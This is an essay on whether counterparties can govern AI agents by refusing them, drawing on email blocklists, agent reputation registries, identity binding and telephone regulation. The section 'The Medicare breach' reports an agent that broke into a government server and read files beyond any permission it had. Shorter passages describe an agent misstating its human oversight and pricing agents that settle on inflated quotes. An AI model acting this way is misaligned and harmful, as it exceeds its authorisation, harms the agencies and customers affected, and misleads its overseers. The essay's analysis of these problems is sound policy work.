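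Suppose a website blocks every agent it recognises but fails to recognise 60% of those that hide what they are. Agents then do better by hiding, since declared agents never get in. The site could make declaring worthwhile by admitting more than 60% of declared agents, for instance by letting them read public pages at a modest speed. It could also punish the hidden agents it catches. Refusing them once is little punishment, because they would have been refused if they had declared themselves. The site also has to make the agent's operator worse off on later visits, which it can do only if it recognises the operator when it returns.

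### Reputation and the cost of a new identity

Web Bot Auth lets a site recognise a returning agent as long as its operator keeps the same domain. But if a site blocks agent.example for bad behaviour, the operator can register another domain, sometimes for less than a dollar, publish a new key and continue sending validly signed requests. Spammers also replace blocked domains with new ones.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, built a mathematical model of this problem. An agent in the model handles customers' money and earns a fee. A better rating and a longer record bring it more business. In each period it either does honest work or steals some of the money it is holding, after which it must start again with a poor reputation or a new identity. Leaving out some smaller costs, stealing pays when

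(θ − f − s) × v > r + L.

Here v is the amount of money the agent handles in a period, θ is the share it could steal, and f is its fee as a share of v. Some markets require a deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals, and s is that deposit as a share of v. On the other side, r is the direct cost of starting again, and L is the present value of the future income the agent loses by doing so.

Suppose an agent charges 5% and could steal 80%. The table uses invented figures and assumes that an agent earns nothing while it rebuilds its reputation.

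| Situation | Extra gain from stealing | Cost of starting again | Does stealing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles $1,000 a week; needs 20 weeks to rebuild | $750 | $1,000 | No |
| Handles $1,000 a week; needs 5 weeks | $750 | $250 | Yes |
| The same, with a 60% deposit | $150 | $250 | No |
| Handles $500 a week; needs 5 weeks; new identity costs $400 | $375 | $525 | No |
| Handles $1,000 a week; needs 5 weeks; new identity costs $400 | $750 | $650 | Yes |

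The first two rows show why reputation fails when an identity is easy to replace. The agent's record is worth the same to its customers in both cases, but in the second the agent can soon build a new one. Fake ratings make the problem worse by speeding this up.

In the last two rows, only the agent with more business steals, even though it has a better reputation to lose, because the amount it can take has grown faster than the cost of starting again. Gatta and colleagues prove that this can happen under certain conditions, though in other cases a better reputation does make an agent more careful. A customer who trusts an agent with more money because of its excellent record may therefore be giving it a reason to steal.

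Punishment also works better if it destroys the whole record, because an agent that keeps its identity after a theft and adds one terrible rating to hundreds of good ones loses less than one that has to start from nothing. Deposits help too, but they tie up money that honest agents could use elsewhere. The model assumes that agents weigh future income against present gain, but Gatta and colleagues do not measure whether real agents do. The model applies most directly to the people who operate the agents.

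An operator will respect a site's rules if its identity is worth more to it than what it could gain by breaking them. Most website visits involve no money that an agent could steal, but the gain could also be a copied database or a thousand sales pitches. OpenAI probably has more to lose than to gain, because millions of people use its domain, but someone who registered a domain this morning does not.

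### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, is the largest public test of reputation for AI agents so far. It went live on 29 January 2026 and provides one registry where agents receive identities and another where their customers can rate them. Anyone can register an agent, and ratings need no approval. The rating registry checks only that the rater is not the agent's registered owner or operator, and an owner can avoid this check by using another account.

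Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. To find suspected fakes, they traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, and flagged groups of reviewers that shared a funder. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings.

| Blockchain | Ratings | Reviewers | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents | Agents with any rating left |
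|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 618 | 41.4% | 1,559 | 1,312 (84.2%) |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 76 | 96.3% | 4,310 | 954 (22.1%) |
| Base | 122,798 | 3,073 | 92.6% | 28,592 | 3,770 (13.2%) |

Removing the suspected fakes leaves roughly 12,000 of about 155,000 ratings, and more than four in five rated agents have none left. Among agents that kept some ratings, the suspected fakes had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

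A shared source of money doesn't prove fraud, since a company might open accounts for genuine customers, but other evidence also suggests fraud. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included no proof of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that most agents' customers would use to pay. Some reviewers also worked through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores and labels.

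Faking a rating costs almost nothing. The median fee was about a quarter of a cent on Base and five and a half cents on Ethereum. If an agent has four ratings that average 80 out of 100, four fake perfect scores would raise its average to 90 and cost about a cent on Base. The registry also does not limit scores to 100. Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single extreme negative score could reduce the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero, despite its 1,552 ratings.

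By 1 September 2026, the registry had grown to 530,266 registered identities and 505,567 ratings across 16 blockchains, according to Shen and colleagues. Only 21,872 accounts had submitted those ratings, an average of 23 each, and one account had written every rating on the Gnosis blockchain. The number of identities is a poor measure of the number of working agents, because in the earlier data only 3% to 15% of registrations on each blockchain had a valid description and listed a service that anyone could use.

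Email's reputation systems also face fake identities, but Gmail can observe how millions of its own users treat a sender's mail. ERC-8004 instead accepts ratings from anyone who pays the fee. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment that others can verify, using the median score so that one extreme rating has little effect, and limiting the combined influence of accounts funded by the same source.

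Zhang and colleagues propose limiting what fake identities can gain, without trying to detect them. In their system, AgentValve, each agent sets how much money it will risk on the agents it trusts, and a payment to a stranger must pass along a chain of these commitments. If two honest agents are each willing to risk $10 on a swindler, and nobody else is, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk with him at any time. Creating 10,000 more identities that vouch for one another would not raise that limit.

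Checking a typical payment this way costs between 4 and 21 cents, at least 33 times the median payment that Shen and colleagues found on Base. Such a check would make sense for a removal firm's deposit but not for reading a web page. The system also must start with a group of agents that everyone accepts as honest, and a new provider pays one of them a fee for its first link. Whoever chooses that group would decide who can vouch for newcomers, a power that ERC-8004's designers tried not to give anyone.

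## Arguments for and against applying email's rules to AI agents

MAPS justified its blocklist by arguing that nobody has a fundamental right to send you email. A removal firm could say the same about an AI agent's enquiries. It could also argue that the people who deal with agents often notice harm before developers do and can act on it immediately.

### The case for refusal by counterparties

An AI company can see the messages its own agent sends to a developer, but not how many others that developer receives. Even the staff of AI Village, who could watch everything their agents did, acted only after recipients complained.

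A complaint is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Kgomo therefore proposes that an agent should be allowed to make first contact only if it gives a verifiable account of its delegation. It would disclose that it is an agent, whose authority it is acting under, what that authority permits, and how to reach someone who can stop it or answer for it. For example, an agent might tell a removal firm that its user has authorised it to collect quotes until the end of June but not to book, so the firm would know not to reserve a van.

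An agent's account of its human oversight has to specify which actions a human approved. The self-described AI journalist that emailed Toby Ord said that a human reviewed its decisions to publish. As Kgomo points out, this did not show that any human had approved the email.

A firm can also block an agent quickly, wherever its operator lives, without proving that anyone broke a law. But the operator can return the next day with a new domain. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose to address this with identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only under agreed conditions, much as police can trace a driver from a number plate but other motorists cannot.

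Chan and colleagues also suggest giving each running copy of an agent its own ID. Millions of people may use the same agent software, and with IDs a firm could refuse one copy without refusing them all. An ID could also connect complaints from several firms about the same copy, or link an agent to the helper agents it creates.

One firm's refusal costs an AI company almost nothing, so refusals change conduct mainly when many counterparties make them. Suppose that access to all counterparties is worth V a year to the company, that refusals cost it a share q of this value, and that better conduct would cost it C. If the refusals end once it reforms, then reform pays when

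q × V > C.

Suppose a company's access to recipients is worth $1 million a year, and having a person approve every first message would cost $150,000 a year. The company gains by reforming once it has lost more than 15% of its access to refusals. But if removal from blocklists is so slow that reform would recover only half the lost access, the company gains only once it has lost more than 30%. A blocklist operator who makes delisting difficult therefore gives senders less reason to improve.

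Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, explain why counterparties need to work together. Their framework, prepared for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three situations. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can change any of them. Organisations that share a marketplace can agree on its rules. On the open internet, nobody has authority over all the agents, so control depends increasingly on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action. The framework mainly concerns agents that deal with other agents, but the removal firms are in much the same position. Reid and colleagues also expect some gaps that voluntary coalitions cannot close.

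Certificates could make joint action easier. Counterparties might deal only with agents that an auditor has certified, for example as having a human approve their messages. Chan and colleagues hope this would start a "race to the top", but they also cite TRUSTe as a reason for caution. The company certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them, and a 2009 study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than others. If a certificate is easy to get, the operators with the most to hide may most want one.

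### People who depend on their agents

Blocking an agent can exclude the person it acts for. A blind man, for example, might use an agent to fill in a removal firm's booking form because the form doesn't work with his screen reader. If the firm blocks all agents, he cannot book. The customers in Amazon's case against Perplexity had also chosen the agent that Amazon wanted to block.

The firm can reply that it is refusing only the tool, since the customer can still telephone. That is a good answer if somebody picks up and offers him the same price. If not, the firm could admit agents that act for one customer at roughly the speed of a person, and block only those that misbehave. This would give up little protection, because a booking form creates no more work when an agent fills it in than when the customer does.

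Identity binding would help a real customer show that he is one, but it could exclude other people. A woman who is moving house to leave a violent partner, for example, may not want twenty removal firms to have her name. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a loss of anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and they do not recommend identity binding for every use. An intermediary could confirm to the firms only that a real person is responsible for the agent. Even then, a leak from the intermediary could do her far more harm than an unwanted enquiry does to a removal firm.

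### Counterparties that cannot refuse

Some counterparties, such as the police and suppliers that dealt with the café agent in Stockholm, cannot realistically refuse contact from agents, but they can sometimes set terms. Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, which separate agents' traffic from everyone else's. An office could then slow or suspend the agents' channel during an emergency and leave the ordinary one open. For this to work, agents would have to use their own channel, and Chan and colleagues suggest attracting them with simpler interfaces and higher limits. They warn that attracting agents may get harder as agents become better at using websites designed for people.

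Consider a permit office that can handle 100 applications a day. People submit 80 by hand and agents submit 300.

| Arrangement | Handwritten applications handled | Agents' applications handled |
|---|---|---|
| One queue, in random order | About 21 | About 79 |
| 80 places reserved for people who apply by hand | 80 | 20 |

Separate channels protect people who apply by hand, but the agents' 300 applications also come from people, and 280 of those applications now have to wait. If the law entitles every applicant to an answer, the office needs more staff, better software or a fee that discourages careless applications. Refusal works much better for a company that can choose its customers than for a public service.

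### The Medicare breach

Counterparties also cannot refuse an agent they haven't noticed. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament.

Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then turned to the Medicare site.

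| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date, after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the site was vulnerable | 88 |

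According to OpenAI's email, the agent read some of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The site had already withheld this data from the public, but the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page. The harm came from what the agent took, and nobody at Services Australia had a chance to decline anything. The case therefore differs from the one Johnson and colleagues had in mind when they argued that data could do little harm if everyone was able to decline it.

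Defenders of email's rules can reply that secure software and laws against hacking are meant to stop break-ins, not spam blocklists. They could add that shared warnings might still help. If the first agency had recognised the failed attempt as an attack and alerted others, Services Australia could have blocked the agent. But staff would have had to spot the attempt and warn others before the agent moved to its next target, and the breach took place between about four and five in the morning.

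The breach also reverses the argument that counterparties see what developers miss, because OpenAI's records contained evidence that Services Australia did not have. Counterparties can act on such evidence only if developers have a duty to share it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's handling of it.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the Australian government's plan for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. A government review also suggested a new offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. A reporting duty alone could have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record of the breach and its email, but not the time before OpenAI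 knew about the breach. To shorten that time, companies would also need a duty to monitor their agents. The government would also need to give companies a better contact than a public inbox, since Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email.

### Protection as a pretext

A company may block a competitor's agent and call this a security measure. Amazon and Google both have agents of their own, so they gain if rival agents have less access.

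One answer is that customers can leave a company that blocks too much. This requires them to have a real choice, which is Post's condition, and many people would find it hard to give up Gmail or Amazon. Where customers have no real choice, competition authorities can intervene, but usually only after a long investigation.

In the meantime, anyone can apply a simpler test by checking whether the company holds its own agents to the same rule. If a shop demands that agents identify themselves and leave when asked, its own shopping agent should do so on other shops' websites. This test would expose crude favouritism, but it would miss a rule that sounds neutral and is easy only for the shop's own agent to meet, such as a requirement to pay through the shop's payment service. For such a rule, a regulator would have to ask whether the shop could protect its customers in a way that excluded fewer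 rivals.

### What refusal cannot reach

Counterparties judge an agent by what it does to them, and may learn little about its goals that way. Suppose the twenty removal firms use agents to set their prices, and the agents settle on quotes 15% higher than the firms would have charged separately. The firms are pleased, so they have no reason to refuse one another's agents. The woman cannot tell that the quotes are too high, and if she rejected them all, she would have nobody to move her furniture.

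Refusal can still give a company that is losing access a reason to train its agents differently. But the company gains access by satisfying counterparties' checks, just as spammers got past authentication checks by signing their mail. Therefore, something other than refusal has to improve agents' conduct where nobody can check it.

Training is not enough either. Gamba and colleagues argue that even an agent that faithfully serves its user is limited by choices other people make before anyone trains it, such as which tools it may use. Chan and colleagues compare training an agent to training a driver, and shared infrastructure to traffic lights. Roads need both, so we should not abandon refusal just because it doesn't change an agent's values, though we should limit what we expect of it.

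### The telephone comparison

Telephone history helps test how much the freedom to refuse matters, because American telephone companies were common carriers with a general duty to connect calls without judging the callers. Johnson and colleagues observed in 2004 that people think of telephones as lifelines and do not take them away even from convicted criminals.

Mail receivers were using the RBL in 1997. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, did not confirm until 2015 that the companies could block unwanted calls for customers who asked. In 2017 the FCC let them block calls from numbers that could not be genuine, such as unassigned ones. In 2019 it let them block other suspicious calls by default, as long as customers could opt out.

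YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, estimated that Americans received about 58 billion automated calls in 2019 and still more than 50 billion in 2024. These totals include wanted calls, such as pharmacy reminders. Telephone companies also face a harder task than mail receivers, because they must decide whether to block a call before the caller says anything, whereas a mail filter can read the message. And callers could easily fake their numbers until the large telephone companies began signing calls in 2021. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the duty to connect, but it suggests that the right to block achieves little without good evidence about who is calling.

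Telephone users could also refuse sales calls collectively by putting their numbers on the national do-not-call registry, which lawful telemarketers had to respect. Email users never got an equivalent. Johnson and colleagues quote a 2004 court decision that compared the registry to a "No Solicitation" sign on a front door. Recipients make the choice, so the telephone company does not need to judge which callers deserve to get through. A similar registry for AI agents could let the removal firms accept enquiries from customers' agents but refuse sales pitches. It would need legal backing and, like the telephone registry, would do little about operators nobody could find.

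The FCC also imposed duties on phone companies when it gave them more freedom to block calls. Companies that block calls because they look suspicious must signal this to the caller and offer a free way to dispute mistakes. Customers can ask for a list of the calls blocked on their line, and nobody may block calls to 911. Federal law does not give Anna a similar right to see which emails Gmail has refused. The telephone rules show that companies can block many calls and still tell people which ones they blocked.

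### Who controls agent protocols

Agents and websites need shared technical rules, and whoever writes these rules also decides what agents and the parties they deal with can do. Anthropic released MCP, the protocol Google will require for agents' access to Gmail, in November 2024 and donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Gamba and colleagues report that companies including Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on the foundation's governing board, and that their influence depends on how much money they contribute.

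Anyone can propose a change to MCP and read the notes of its maintainers' meetings. But no user or public-interest group has a formal seat, and people harmed by a decision have no formal way to challenge it. Gamba and colleagues warn that agents could follow the same path as email, where the organised ability to contest filtering collapsed. They think this could happen faster with agents, because volunteers ran email blocklists for about eight years before the industry formed M3AAWG, whereas MCP had an industry board within about thirteen months.

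Supporters of a common protocol can answer that it increases choice. If every large company connected agents in its own way, a small developer would have to support them all, and many would support only the biggest. MCP is openly licensed, and anyone can run software that uses it. Gamba and colleagues accept this but point out that most agents run on a provider's servers, and the provider decides which outside services they may use. Gmail is an example of another limit, since Google uses the open protocol but lets only partners' agents send mail. An open protocol makes alternatives easier to build, but companies can still refuse to admit them.

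Gamba and colleagues want formal seats for users and the public, and note that the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the development of internet standards, already directs that protocols should favour end users when interests conflict. Favouring end users could make matters worse for counterparties such as the removal firms, which are not users of the woman's agent. A board that represented only AI companies and their users might agree that agents should be able to contact anyone. Gamba and colleagues admit that giving users more power can harm others, but do not propose a way to settle such conflicts.

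### Federal law and state experiments

Coyne warns in Issues in Science and Technology that the federal government could do to state AI laws what CAN-SPAM did to state spam laws. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in Congress, but an executive order later tied some federal broadband grants to the repeal of state AI laws that the administration considers onerous. OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce have complained of a "patchwork" of state rules, the same word Senator Ron Wyden used when he argued for CAN-SPAM.

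The case for uniform rules across states is quite strong for agents. An agent can write to firms in all fifty states within a minute and may lack information about where each one is. Small developers are the least able to afford legal advice on fifty sets of rules. Coyne accepts that common standards make compliance easier, but argues that companies tend to raise the point when state laws become expensive for them.

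Uniformity matters more for some rules than for others. If every state required a different label for messages from AI agents, filters would be harder to write and honest developers would struggle to comply, so a single label would help almost everyone. But states can try different rules on whether recipients can sue without making agents incompatible. A federal AI law modelled on CAN-SPAM could leave Cloudflare free to block agents but give a removal firm no remedy against one that got through.

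### Safeguards

Suppose the removal firms set up a shared blocklist, and its operator adds agent.example after thirty firms complain of repeated enquiries. The woman's agent then gets no quotes, even though it has written to each firm only once.

She first needs to know that her agent was refused. The firms' servers should return a clear refusal that names the list, and her agent should tell her this instead of reporting that no firm was available. The firms also need to know, because they are losing a customer. A weekly count of refused agents, with a few examples, would let them check whether the list is too strict.

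The agent's company needs reasons, which the operator could give without revealing how it detects bad agents. The operator could state the type of violation and provide some of the messages, with the firms' names removed. The company might then discover that a single customer caused the complaints, and close that account.

An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision, and that person should answer within perhaps two working days. If nobody answers in time, the listing could lapse unless there is evidence of serious harm such as fraud. The woman should be able to appeal without paying or hiring a lawyer. While she waits, the operator could let her agent through if its ID distinguishes it from the copy that caused the trouble.

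Competing lists would give the firms a choice and limit the damage from one operator's mistakes, but they would also weaken the pressure on agent companies. In the earlier example, an agent company gained by reforming only if it lost more than 15% of its access to refusals. If four lists each covered 10% of that access, no single listing would be enough. The operators could solve much of this by sharing evidence in a common format but deciding separately. A persistent offender would then probably appear on at least two lists and lose at least 20% of its access, while an agent that one operator listed by mistake would lose only 10%.

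The people affected also need to take part in writing the rules. For this blocklist, they would include removal firms, agent developers and customers who rely on agents, some of whom would need their costs paid to participate. Gamba and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which must invite public comment on its rules and can be challenged in court. They also describe how companies can get around such openness. European rules made investment advisers document how they assess a client's appetite for risk, but automated advisers kept much of their discretion through the wording of their questionnaires and their choice of default funds. Participants would therefore also need a say over the blocklist's default settings, which most removal firms would never change.
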